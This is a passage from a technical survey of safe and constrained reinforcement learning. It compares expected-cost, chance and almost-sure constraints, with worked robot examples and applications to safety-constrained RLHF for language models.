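An almost-sure constraint may be impossible to satisfy. For example, if every available action has a safety cost of 0.5 and the limit is 0.1, no action is safe. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues therefore assume that the agent can always call for an emergency stop, which returns it to the start. Their algorithm also has to estimate the safety cost from data, so its guarantee holds only with high probability, even though the constraint must hold with probability one. According to the survey, policies under almost-sure constraints usually earn less reward because fewer actions are allowed.

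### Averages in language-model training

Researchers have used all three kinds of constraint to train language models, which write text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies to the same prompt. A reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and training adjusts the language model to produce replies with higher reward-model scores. In MDP terms, each token is an action and each reply is a trajectory.

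*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adds a separate cost model, which learns from people's judgments of harm. It gives harmful replies a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. The stated goal is an almost-sure constraint, that every reply to every prompt has a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues consider this difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limit the average cost over prompts and replies instead:

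E[cost of a reply] + margin ≤ 0

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) says that many researchers relax the problem this way because it is hard to keep every possible reply from a neural network below the limit.

After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of harmful replies on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This lower rate was measured, and the constraint does not guarantee it. If someone sent 100 prompts like these and the replies were independent, the probability of at least one harmful reply would still be about 92%. The rate in ordinary use would presumably be lower, because many of the evaluation prompts were designed to provoke harmful replies.

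The constraint itself allows a much higher rate, because very harmless replies can offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model's replies to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies the constraint even though the second reply is harmful.

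A margin of 2 wouldn't change this result. Markov's inequality doesn't apply directly either, because it requires nonnegative costs. If no reply could cost less than −10, the designer could apply the inequality to the cost plus 10. The average cost would then have to be −9.5 or less to guarantee that at most 5% of replies are harmful.

Peng and colleagues replace each cost with max(cost, 0), so that harmless replies count as zero. The average of these costs can be zero only if no reply is harmful, so requiring a zero average restores the almost-sure constraint. They tested both constraints on a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Training with the ordinary average constraint made it no safer, while training with the new costs reduced the number of unsafe replies.

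### High-confidence, chance and almost-sure methods for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add statistical confidence to Safe RLHF. Their method has three stages:

1. It divides the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. It trains the model under a stricter cost limit than the real one, so that the model is likely to pass the test.
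3. It computes an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost from the test set. If the bound is within the real limit, it returns the model. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found", and the user can fall back on an earlier model.

The probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ, apart from a normal approximation in the test. This guarantee is still about expected cost, and δ covers only the randomness in the data, although *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes the method as replacing the expectation constraint with a high-confidence guarantee. For example, half of a model's replies might have a cost of −10 and the other half a cost of 5. With 1,000 test prompts and δ = 0.05, the upper bound on its average cost would typically be about −2.1, so the model would pass a test with a limit of zero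 even though half of its replies are harmful.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. For every threshold x, the cost of the new model's replies must exceed x no more often than the cost of a reference model's replies. This amounts to a chance constraint at every threshold, with the reference model setting the allowed probability. It rules out lowering the average cost by making high-cost replies more common, but if 10% of the reference model's replies are harmful, 10% of the new model's may be too.

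Entesari and Fazlyab set an absolute level instead. Fine-tuning a model, or training it further, for a new task can damage the safety behaviour it learned earlier, so they measure how much less likely the model has become to produce each of 5,000 safe example replies. In their experiments, they allow the drop in log-probability to exceed 0.1 for at most 5% of the examples.

A yes-or-no count is unsuitable for gradient-based training, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a function that is never smaller than the count. With their main settings, this function is the increase in loss divided by 0.1, or zero if the loss has not increased. The method therefore limits the average increase, counting improvements as zero, to 0.05 · 0.1 = 0.005. This again uses the conversion by Markov's inequality and is just as conservative. Unlike in Safe RLHF, improvements on some examples can't offset damage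 to others. They report better results than earlier defences for three models and three tasks, even when half of the fine-tuning data was deliberately harmful.

In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) aim for an almost-sure constraint without retraining the model. Their system, InferenceGuard, gives each reply a safety budget and subtracts the cost of each new piece of text. The remaining budget becomes part of the state, and a reply that uses it up receives a very large penalty. During generation, the system compares possible continuations and keeps those with the best predicted outcome. Ji and colleagues prove that if the penalty is infinite, any policy with a finite expected cost stays within the budget with probability one.

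Probability one is a more realistic aim here than on a windy ledge, because the only randomness in a reply comes from the choice of tokens, and the system can discard a bad continuation before anyone reads it. Even so, the measured share of safe replies was 91.04% for Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and 100% for a model that had already been through Safe RLHF. The practical system uses a finite penalty and searches only some of the possible continuations, so the theorem doesn't guarantee its results. The 100% score doesn't establish probability one either, because it was measured on a finite set of prompts.

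A constraint on a learned cost is also limited by the accuracy of the cost model. In the Safe RLHF experiments, the cost model used for the final comparison correctly classified 85.83% of test replies as safe or unsafe. A language model could keep this cost below zero on every reply and still produce harmful replies that the cost model misclassifies as safe.

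## How can a chance constraint be solved as an expected-cost constraint?

Linear programming can solve a known CMDP because the expected cost is a sum over steps. The probability that a trajectory fails depends on the whole history, so it isn't such a sum in general. It becomes such a sum if the state also records whether the trajectory has already failed.

### A flag for the first failure

Add a flag to the state. It starts at 0, switches to 1 when the system first enters an unsafe state, and then stays at 1. Charge a cost of 1 at the step where the flag switches and nothing at any other step. A trajectory that fails then costs exactly 1, however many unsafe steps it contains, and a safe trajectory costs 0. So

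E[C] = 1 · P(trajectory fails) + 0 · P(trajectory stays safe) = P(trajectory fails)

A joint chance constraint at level ξ is therefore exactly equivalent to an expected-cost constraint with budget d = ξ. The conversion at most doubles the number of states.

On the ledge, the "fallen" state already works as a flag because the robot cannot leave it. The expected total cost over H steps is therefore the robot's probability of falling, 1 − (1 − p)^H.

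The flag matters when the robot can recover from a failure. Without it, every unsafe step costs 1, so the robot that enters an unsafe area on 1% of its trips and stays for 50 steps has an expected cost of 0.5. On another route, it might enter on 4% of trips but leave after one step, for an expected cost of 0.04. A budget of 0.05 would permit only the second route, even though it fails four times as often. With the flag, the expected costs are 0.01 and 0.04, so the budget permits both routes. Counting every unsafe step is right only if a long stay in the unsafe area is worse than a short one.

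The usual penalty method also works on the new problem, with the multiplier λ as the penalty for one failure. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, use dynamic programming to find the best policy for each λ, and narrow λ down to two very close values whose policies have failure rates on either side of the limit ξ. They then choose at random between the two policies, with the probability that brings the overall failure rate to ξ.

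The equality holds only if a failure has the same cost at every step. Many learning algorithms discount later costs by a factor γ per step, and with γ = 0.99 a failure at step 100 adds only 0.37 to the total cost. Shen and colleagues prove that a limit on the discounted number of unsafe steps can still enforce a chance constraint if γ is close enough to 1 and the period is short enough, but their theorem doesn't specify which values are sufficient.

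### Why the policy needs the flag

The best action can depend on whether the trajectory has already failed, so a policy based only on the current position may do badly. Ni and Kamgarpour show this with a six-state example. From s₀, the system moves to s₁ or s₂ with probability 1/2 each, and both lead to s₃. There the agent chooses between a₀, which leads to the goal s₄, and a₁, which leads to s₅. The only reward is 1, given in s₅. Both s₂ and s₅ are unsafe, and the probability of reaching the goal without entering either must be at least 0.4.

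Half of all trajectories fail at s₂, before the agent has made any choice. An agent that remembers this can always take a₁ after s₂, since the trajectory has already failed. After s₁, it takes a₀ with probability 0.8. It succeeds with probability 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.4, as required, and its expected reward is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.6.

Without memory, the agent must take a₀ at s₃ with the same probability q regardless of how it got there. It succeeds with probability 0.5q, so q must be at least 0.8. Every trajectory passes through s₃, so the expected reward is 1 − q, which is at most 0.2. Ni and Kamgarpour report 0.1 for this policy, which appears to be an error. Their stated transitions give 0.2, while counting only the trajectories through s₁ gives 0.1. The conclusion still holds, but memory triples the reward instead of multiplying it by six.

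Ni and Kamgarpour prove that some optimal policy uses only the current state, the step number and a flag, so the agent doesn't need to remember the whole history. Their flag has three values ("failed", "succeeded" and "undecided") because the system must also reach a goal. The success probability is then the expected value of a reward that is 1 if the trajectory ends with the flag at "succeeded" and 0 otherwise.

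### Carrying the remaining budget

For a limit on accumulated cost, a yes-or-no flag is not enough. Whether the next action takes the robot over budget depends on how much it has already spent. The state therefore needs the remaining budget z, which starts at d and changes by

z_{h+1} = z_h − c(s_h, a_h)

Since costs are never negative, z stays below zero once it falls there, so its sign serves as the flag. If the designer charges 1 when z first becomes negative, the expected charge equals P(C > d). In the earlier two-step example, where the robot could choose an action of cost 1 at each step and had a budget of 1, the robot can use z at the second step to check whether taking that action would exceed the budget.

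Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, use the same variable for an almost-sure constraint. They allow for discounted costs, so their update is

z_{t+1} = (z_t − c(s_t, a_t)) / γ

Dividing the remaining budget by γ keeps the rule the same at every step. With γ = 0.9, a robot that has 1 unit left and uses 0.28 has 0.72 left. Costs at the next step count only 0.9 times as much, so the robot starts that step with a budget of 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8.

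Their method then removes the constraint and changes the objective. The learner minimises a task cost, such as the time or energy it uses, but once z is negative, a penalty n replaces that cost at every step. As with InferenceGuard, an infinite penalty keeps the best policy within the budget with probability one, provided that some policy has a finite expected cost. In practice n must be finite, and the best policy may then have a small risk of exceeding the budget if this lowers the task cost enough. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal value approaches that of the infinite penalty as n grows.

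The change affects only the environment, so it works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. On a pendulum swing-up task, three standard algorithms with this change stayed within the budget on every test trajectory, while methods that limit the average cost went over budget on some. In the more complex Safety Gym tasks, where a simulated robot has to reach a goal without entering unsafe areas, a few trajectories still went over budget. Sootla and colleagues describe the pendulum policies as safe with probability one, but they tested each policy on only 100 trajectories. A policy that goes over budget on 3% of trajectories has about a 5% chance of staying within it on all 100.

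A larger penalty doesn't always help in practice. On a double pendulum, increasing the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced violations, but some returned at 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute their return to numerical problems in training.

They also tried removing z from the state while keeping the penalty. On the double pendulum, the policy then left much of its budget unused and did worse at the task, presumably because its input no longer showed how close it was to the limit. Removing z made little difference on the swing-up task, because every trajectory starts in nearly the same position and so has about the same budget left at any given time.

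Because d is only the starting value of z, the same policy can work for many budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained a policy with starting budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, and it also worked for fixed budgets of 40 and 80. This approach does not make the learner safe during training.

### What a budget grid costs

If costs are arbitrary real numbers, z can take too many values for a table, so dynamic programming has to round it to a grid. Lu and Yi round the starting budget down and each cost up. Any policy that passes the rounded test therefore also meets the original limit, but the test rejects some policies that meet that limit.

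Suppose a trip has 100 steps that each cost 0.0092, and the budget is d = 1. The true total is 0.92, which is within budget. On a grid of width 0.004, each cost rounds up to 0.012 and the total becomes 1.2, so the policy fails. On a grid of width 0.001, each cost rounds up to 0.01 and the total is exactly 1, so the policy passes.

Rounding adds an error of less than one grid width η per step, or less than Hη over a trip of H steps. Setting η = ε/H keeps the total error below ε and gives about dH/ε budget levels. For d = 1, H = 100 and ε = 0.05, there are 2,000 levels. A robot with 1,000 possible positions then has two million combinations of position and budget at each of the 100 steps. A second budget with the same grid multiplies the number of combinations by 2,000.

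McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, round the other way, so their program underestimates the cost so far and never rejects a policy that meets the real limit. The policy it returns earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit, but may exceed the limit by up to Hη. A designer who can't accept any excess can run the same program with the limit reduced by ε. The resulting policy stays within the real limit, but may earn far less reward. For example, if a delivery needs exactly one full battery, the program will find no policy that completes it when the limit is set to 99% of a battery.

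Continuous positions need a grid too. Schmid and colleagues prove that when a policy computed on a grid controls the real system, its probability of staying safe is lower by at most H · L · V · Δ. Here L limits how fast the probability density of the next state changes with the current position, V is the volume of the safe region and Δ is the diameter of a grid cell. Halving Δ halves this bound, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For the noise, field and grid in their experiments, the bound is several thousand, which is uninformative because a probability can't fall by more than 1. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the safety levels they report, which they measured in simulation.

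### Policies that use up their permitted failures

An exact solution to a chance-constrained problem can still be undesirable. Schmid and colleagues simulated a delivery robot that had 15 steps to reach a target on a field with obstacles. The objective was to use as little energy as possible, and the robot had to reach the target safely on at least 60% of trips.

The optimal policy for this problem abandoned many trips by leaving the robot near the start, where it used almost no energy, and took a long, safe route on the others. In the "Simple" environment, failed trips had an average cost of 0.96 and safe trips 16.38. Trips failed because staying near the start had a low cost and the constraint allows 40% of trips to fail, not because the robot had accidents on difficult stretches. Requiring more safety changed only how many trips the robot abandoned, while the cost of the safe ones stayed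 the same.

This may be acceptable if people can tolerate the failure and benefit from the saving. Schmid and colleagues mention an office that reaches 26 °C in summer instead of 23 °C. But no airline would accept a crash to save fuel.

An obvious remedy is to count the cost of safe trips only. But then a policy could erase an expensive trip from the total by crashing before the end. Schmid and colleagues avoid this by giving each trajectory a weight w between 0 and 1 that applies to both its cost and its safety:

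minimise E[w · cost] subject to E[w · 1{safe}] ≥ 1 − ξ

Here 1{safe} is 1 for a safe trajectory and 0 otherwise. The best choice of w is 0 for every unsafe trajectory and for safe ones whose cost is above a certain threshold. A high-cost trajectory with w = 0 is already not counted, so a crash would not lower the cost.

The program chooses w at the end of the trip based on whether the trip was safe and how much it cost. The state therefore includes a failure flag and the running cost, and the problem is again a CMDP. The table gives the average costs in four environments, first for the standard policy and then for the new one.

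| Environment | Safe trips | Failed trips | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 → 16.23 | 0.96 → 6.85 | 9.84 → 12.53 |
| Simple-Slit | 16.23 → 14.31 | 0.68 → 6.75 | 9.46 → 11.39 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 → 12.63 | 0.72 → 6.83 | 8.47 → 10.16 |
| Balls | 9.21 → 7.04 | 0.73 → 4.10 | 5.85 → 5.93 |

The cost of safe trips fell in every environment, by 24% in "Balls" but only 1% in "Simple". The reduction depends on whether there is a risky shortcut worth taking, such as the narrow gap in an obstacle in "Simple-Slit". The new policy still fails on about 40% of trips, but while trying to reach the target.

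The remedy raised the average cost of all trips in every environment, by 27% in "Simple", so an operator who also pays for the energy of failed trips would prefer the standard policy. Adding 225 levels of running cost to a grid of 50 by 50 positions gives 562,500 states, and each value of λ took about a minute and a half to solve. A version that used reinforcement learning instead of dynamic programming took at least an hour and a half in total. Its safe trips had the lowest cost in "Simple", but it did worse than dynamic programming in the other three environments and never learned to use the slit.

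Optimal policies can also differ in how safe they are. Suppose the required safety is 25%, and one action costs nothing but is never safe, while another costs 1 and is safe half the time. Always taking the second action, with w = 1/2 for the safe trajectories, has the same weighted cost as taking it half the time with w = 1. Both policies are optimal, but the first is safe on 50% of trajectories and the second on 25%. Schmid and colleagues propose a second optimisation that picks the safest of the optimal policies, although they found no such ties in their larger experiments.

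### Policies that flip a coin

The conversion to a CMDP gives the best policy if the robot may choose actions at random. Shen and colleagues prove that some optimal policy chooses between at most two actions in each state, by flipping a coin whose bias may depend on the state. They call this a flipping-based policy. Each action has an expected reward and a probability of staying safe, and a random choice averages both. With only one limit to meet, two actions are enough to reach the best average. If no failure is permitted, the robot doesn't need to choose at random, because every action it might pick has to be safe and it can take the best one.

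Shen and colleagues tested the idea on a point that moves to a goal past several dangerous regions. At a 17% risk of entering one, the best deterministic policy they found went around them and earned a mean reward of 0.87. A flipping policy with the same risk earned 1.83. It sometimes crossed between the regions and otherwise took an even safer way around than the deterministic policy did. When the risk limit was above about 22%, the deterministic policy could cross every time within the limit, and the flipping policy no longer had an advantage.

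More generally, Shen and colleagues prove that mixing two policies helps wherever the best reward from a deterministic policy is a strictly convex function of the permitted risk. The theorem covers a robot that flips a coin once, at the start, and then follows one policy for the whole trip, so its failure probability is the weighted average of the two policies' failure probabilities. Their practical algorithm flips again at every step, and the average no longer gives the robot's failure probability. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, a robot that keeps switching between them may drive into it.

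### Without the coin

*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, which few passengers would want. But finding the best deterministic policy under an expected-cost constraint is NP-hard, whereas linear programming finds the best randomised one in polynomial time.

Suppose a dispatcher sends the robot on one of two routes with equal probability. The first route has a shortcut that saves 10 minutes with a 6% risk of failure, and the second has one that saves 12 minutes with an 8% risk. The permitted risk is 5% per trip, averaged over the two routes. Taking both shortcuts has an average risk of 7%, so a deterministic policy can take only one. The best choice is the second, which saves 6 minutes on average. A randomised policy can take the first shortcut whenever it is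 available and the second with probability 1/2. Its average risk is exactly 5%, and it saves 8 minutes on average.

With many routes, the deterministic problem is to choose the set of shortcuts that saves the most time within a limit on total risk. This is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit, and it is NP-hard. The problem becomes easy if the robot can flip a coin. It takes shortcuts in order of time saved per unit of risk, starting with the highest, and flips a coin to decide whether to take the last one, which fits only partly within the risk limit.

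McMahan gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a nearly optimal deterministic policy that satisfies the constraint. The algorithm handles expected-cost constraints, almost-sure constraints, and budgets that must hold at every moment. The state includes the reward that the policy still has to earn, because rounding rewards slightly lowers performance but doesn't break the safety limit.

McMahan's algorithm does not cover chance constraints in general, but it should apply to those that limit the probability of reaching an unsafe state, because the flag turns them into expected-cost constraints. McMahan, crediting Xu and Mannor, states that even finding one policy that satisfies a chance constraint is NP-hard. This must refer to limits on an accumulated cost, because for unsafe states, dynamic programming finds a policy with the lowest possible failure probability in polynomial time. That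 policy is feasible if its failure probability is at most ξ.

### Budgets that the robot may never exceed

McMahan and Zhu study anytime constraints, which require the total cost so far to stay within the budget at every step with probability one. If costs are never negative, this is the same as an almost-sure limit on the total. If some costs are negative, as when a vehicle refuels, the anytime constraint is stricter, because the vehicle can't use fuel before it gets it.

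Under an anytime constraint, flipping a coin to choose between actions doesn't help, because every action the coin might select has to respect the budget, and the robot can always take the most rewarding of them. The problem is still NP-complete, even with one state, two actions and no randomness. At each step, the robot either takes an item, with its reward and cost, or skips it, which is the knapsack problem again. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that respects them all is NP-hard.

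The difficulty depends on how many different totals the robot might have spent. If every cost is a whole percentage of the battery and the robot never recharges, there are at most 101 totals, and dynamic programming is fast. If the costs are arbitrary decimals, the number of totals can double at every step, reaching up to 2¹⁵, or 32,768, after 15 steps. In McMahan and Zhu's experiments with random costs, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. The rounded method, with a permitted overspend of 10%, took about two seconds for 100 steps.

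## When does bandit-style safe exploration carry over to sequential problems?

Dynamic programming with a failure flag or a budget needs a model of how the world responds to each action. A robot has to stay safe while it learns this model. In bandits, Safe-LUCB and SafeOpt stay safe during learning by choosing only actions that are safe for every value in their confidence sets. In an MDP, the same check can fail even if the learner knows every cost exactly.

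Suppose a strip of ice beside the delivery robot's detour slopes down to a pit. Stepping onto the ice does no harm, so it has cost 0. Once on the ice, the robot slides downhill whatever it does, and in the last position before the pit every action has cost 1. A learner that compares only the cost of its next action with the limit will step onto the ice and later have no safe action left.

This can't happen in the bandit problems above, because an action that is safe in the first round remains available and safe in every later round. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, explain that a learner can also treat each step of an MDP separately if only actions can be unsafe, because every state it reaches offers a safe action. If states can be unsafe too, the learner has to consider which states an action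 could lead to.

### The largest set in which the robot can stay safe

If the designer knows which next states are possible, a simple procedure finds every state from which the robot can stay safe for ever:

1. Start with all states that are acceptable in themselves.
2. Remove every state where each action has at least one possible next state outside the current set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round removes nothing.

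For example, take a grid with columns A to C and rows 1 to 4, numbered from the top. The robot can wait or move one cell in any direction. Column C is the icy slope, where the robot slides down one cell per step whatever it does, and C4 is the pit. In B2, a gust may override the robot's action and blow it into C2.

The procedure starts with the 11 cells other than the pit. The first round removes C3, because the robot slides from there into C4. The second removes C2, which leads to C3. The third removes C1, which leads to C2, and B2, where the gust may carry the robot to C2. In the fourth round, the robot can wait safely in each of the seven remaining cells, so the procedure stops.

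| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Safe | Safe | Removed in round 3 |
| Row 2 | Safe | Removed in round 3 | Removed in round 2 |
| Row 3 | Safe | Safe | Removed in round 1 |
| Row 4 | Safe | Safe | Pit |

B4 is next to the pit but stays in the set because the robot can wait there. C1 is removed, even though it is three cells from the pit. Checking one or two steps ahead would not reveal the danger of C1, and a longer slope would require checking further ahead.

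After n rounds, the set contains exactly the states from which the robot can guarantee n more safe steps. A trip with H steps therefore needs at most H rounds. With finitely many states, the procedure eventually stops by itself, because every round except the last removes at least one state. Control engineers call the final set the maximal controlled invariant set.

Once the robot is in this set, it can avoid traps by checking one step at a time. Before each action, it checks that all possible next states are in the set and that the action has an acceptable cost.

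### When noise can reach the pit from anywhere

The procedure removes B2 whether the gust occurs on half of all steps or on one in a million, because either way the robot can't be certain of staying safe.

If the same gust could occur in every cell, the procedure would remove every cell within five rounds. A1 would be removed last, because the robot needs two gusts and then three steps on the ice to reach the pit from there. If noise could carry the robot from any cell to any other in a single step, as Gaussian noise can on open ground, the first round would empty the set. When the set is empty, no policy can keep the robot safe with probability one, so the designer has to choose a chance level ξ above zero.

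The set becomes empty only if noise can take the robot to the pit whatever actions it takes. A cell can be safe even if some actions would lead the robot from it to the pit. Shi and colleagues argue that no algorithm can avoid unsafe states in a linear MDP, where the transition probabilities are linear in known features of the state and action, because every state can eventually lead to every other. This claim seems too strong, because any finite MDP has this linear form if each state-action pair has its own feature. That includes the grid above, where seven cells are safe.

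Under a chance constraint, calling a single state safe or unsafe may no longer make sense. Suppose the gust in B2 has probability 0.001 and ξ = 0.01. A robot that spends ten steps in B2 during a trip has a risk of just under 1%, while one that spends eleven has a risk of about 1.1%. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, use a similar example to argue that safety should be a property of policies and not of states, because safety depends on how often the robot visits a state.

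### Being able to return

A robot can also get stuck without coming to harm. The set that the removal procedure finds includes a crater with a flat floor and steep walls, because the robot can stay at the bottom forever. But it can't explore anything else from there. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore define safety as the ability to return home. They compare a safe robot to a skier who avoids a valley that has no lift.

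In their definition, the robot explores until someone recalls it at a random time, and then follows a return policy. The trip is safe if the robot gets home with at least a chosen probability, such as 0.98. The paper calls this probability of success δ. It is averaged over both the robot's beliefs about the map and the world's randomness, so the remaining 2% combines the risk that those beliefs are wrong with the risk of bad luck.

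A single return policy has to work across the possible maps, so it isn't enough for each map to contain some way home. If the robot drops down a ledge knowing only that one of two passages leads home and the other ends in a pit, a way back exists, but the robot has to guess which passage to take.

Planning with the average map also fails. Suppose a gate on the way home is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. Planning with the average amounts to resampling the gate's state at every attempt, with a 50% chance that it is open each time, so the plan assumes that a robot that keeps trying will eventually get through. Because the gate's state is actually fixed, the robot has a 50% chance of never getting home.

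Moldovan and Abbeel prove that it is NP-hard in general to decide whether a trip is safe in this sense. Their proof encodes a logic puzzle called 3SAT, which asks whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that every condition of the form "X or Y or Z" holds. In effect, the robot has to cross one wall per condition on its way home, and each wall has three gates. A gate is open if its variable has the right value, and under the robot's beliefs all combinations of values are equally likely. The robot has some chance of getting home if and only if the puzzle has a solution. The problem is hard because one unknown fact can open or close many gates at once. When the map is known, dynamic programming easily finds the best way home.

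Their algorithm therefore uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. It plans with the average map but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty at every step. It can then find the return policy by solving an ordinary MDP and the exploration policy by solving a constrained one. Every policy that meets this condition is safe, but the condition also rules out some safe policies. In one test, the robot had an 80% chance of being able to return from a move, but the algorithm allowed the move only when the required chance of return was 60% or lower.

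Moldovan and Abbeel found that the safety condition made exploration more productive on simulated Martian terrain. They measured how much a rover reduced the entropy, or uncertainty, of its height map in 15,000 steps. The reduction was 7,680 at a safety level of 0.98 and 35,975 at 0.70. Without the condition, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, and the reduction was only 3,214.

The risk in this method can accumulate over a long run. The algorithm replans after every step and treats its current position as the new home, so each plan has its own permitted risk. At a safety level of 0.98, that risk is 0.02 per plan, and the union bound on the total risk reaches 100% after 50 plans.

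### Expanding from known ground

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extends SafeOpt to MDPs. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that the robot knows exactly where each action leads but doesn't know each state's safety score, which must stay above a threshold. Like SafeOpt, it also assumes that the score varies smoothly.

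The removal procedure starts with a large set and shrinks it. SafeMDP starts with a few states that the designers know to be safe, and adds a state only if it passes three tests:

- The confidence intervals and the smoothness of the score show that the state is safe.
- The robot can reach it in one step from the previous safe set.
- The robot can return from it to the previous safe set through states that pass the first test.

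The robot then takes the shortest safe path to the most uncertain state where a measurement might expand the set, measures there and repeats the tests.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state on the robot's path is safe. The algorithm also finds the whole region that the robot can explore safely, up to a chosen accuracy. The failure probability δ is a confidence error because it comes only from measurement noise. The chance level ξ is zero because the movements are deterministic. As in SafeOpt, a single event covers all measurements, so δ does not grow with the number of steps.

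The confidence intervals that the theorem requires are extremely wide. They extend √β_t standard deviations either way, where

β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ)

Here B limits how irregular the score can be, and γ_t is the most information that t measurements can provide about it. Even with B = 1, γ_t = 1 and δ = 0.05, the interval for the first measurement extends about 90 standard deviations in each direction.

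In their experiment, Turchetta and colleagues instead set β = 2, or about 1.4 standard deviations. Under the model, the true score at a given state then has about an 8% chance of being below the interval. They acknowledge that this choice aims for safety in each iteration rather than across all of them, so the theorem doesn't cover the experiment. Encouragingly, the simulated rover still explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. A version that ignored whether it could get back soon got stuck.

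### A limit at every step

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) allows unknown random transitions but assumes that every state has a known safe action. This assumption rules out traps, because the removal procedure would remove no states. The learner can check whether each action is safe as in a bandit, and needs to learn the transitions only to earn more reward.

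Their algorithm assumes that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear in known features, and it chooses safe actions much as Safe-LUCB does. With probability at least 1 − δ, its confidence ellipsoids contain the true cost parameters for all states, steps and episodes, so every action is safe. Here δ bounds the probability that any of the ellipsoids is wrong, and it doesn't grow with the horizon.

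A longer horizon H instead increases the regret bound. The width of the ellipsoids depends on H, and the bound includes the factor 2H/(τ − c₀) + 1, where τ is the limit and c₀ is the cost of the known safe action. With H = 10 and τ − c₀ = 0.1, this factor is 201.

The guarantee covers only the cost function, not everything that may happen after an action. If the cost is a motor's torque, keeping it below the limit at every step protects the motor for the whole trip. But if the cost is the probability of a fall, the risk still accumulates from step to step, as it does on the ledge.

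Amani and colleagues also give a version that chooses actions at random and limits only the expected cost of each choice. They describe it as having no constraint violation. But with a limit of 0.5, it may flip a fair coin at every step to choose between actions of cost 0 and cost 1. Over ten steps, the robot then has a 99.9% chance of taking at least one action above the limit.

Shi and colleagues drop the assumption that every state has a safe action. In each episode, their algorithm works backwards from the last step and estimates which states are safe at each step, using the upper end of its confidence range for each cost. The robot may take an action only if every state the action could lead to is in the estimated safe set for the next step. This is the removal procedure with estimated costs instead of known ones. Because the algorithm considers every possible next state, ξ is zero,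 and the remaining risk is that the confidence ranges are wrong.

The algorithm must be given at least one safe way through the whole episode and the set of next states possible after each action, though not their probabilities. Shi and colleagues argue that no safe learner can do well without this information. If it wrongly implies that an action can lead to the pit, the learner will never try that action, even if it is the best one. If it omits a real path to the pit, the learner may take that path. For the delivery robot, the designers would need to know every cell into which the wind might blow it. The algorithm's regret bound grows as √K in the number of episodes K, but as H³ in the horizon H.

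### An emergency stop

The emergency stop that Wachi and colleagues (2023) assume also lets the agent escape traps. Their algorithm, MASE, needs an error bound for the cost estimates that holds everywhere with probability at least 1 − δ. It permits an action only if the estimated cost plus this bound is within the limit for that step. When the agent reaches a state with no permitted action, it uses the stop before taking another action and returns to the start.

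The algorithm also penalizes the action that led to this state, so the agent learns to avoid the trap. The penalty is small while the cost estimates are uncertain, because the state may have a safe action after all, and it grows as the estimates improve. MASE also revises penalties from earlier episodes.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent meets the limit at every step of every episode, so the confidence error again does not grow with the horizon. But the theorem assumes that the stop always works. On the ice, the stop might be a crane that lifts the robot out before it slides further. If the crane failed once in 100 uses and training needed 50 rescues, the chance of at least one failed rescue would be 39.5%. More trips, or longer ones, may well require more rescues. Wachi and colleagues call the reliance on human help a major limitation, particularly in remote or hazardous places.

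In simulated navigation tasks, MASE stayed within the safety limit in every episode, including during training. Its final policy earned less reward than the other methods' policies, which Wachi and colleagues attribute to emergency stops that cut exploration short. The experiments estimated costs with a deep Gaussian process, which the theorem does not cover.

### Checking a policy in many possible worlds

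Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider robots with Gaussian noise, where a guarantee that every state stays safe is usually impossible. They limit the expected total cost of each episode instead. Their algorithm draws M possible models of the robot's movements from a Gaussian process and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is low enough in all of them:

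expected cost in model m ≤ d − tightening, for m = 1, …, M

If M is large enough, at least one of the models is probably close to the truth. The tightening allows for the remaining difference, so a policy that passes the test in this model also meets the budget d in the real environment. The learner doesn't need to know which model it is. As data arrive, the algorithm moves any prediction outside its latest confidence interval to the nearest end of that interval.

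With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected cost is within the budget d in every episode. The 2δ bound on the chance that this guarantee fails doesn't grow with the number of episodes. Even when the guarantee holds, the actual cost of an episode can exceed the budget, because only the expected cost is limited. If each unsafe step costs 1, the guarantee also caps the chance of an episode containing an unsafe step at d, and this risk adds up over the episodes.

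The horizon also affects how accurate the closest model has to be. The tightening is

ζ √n · H² · C_max / σ

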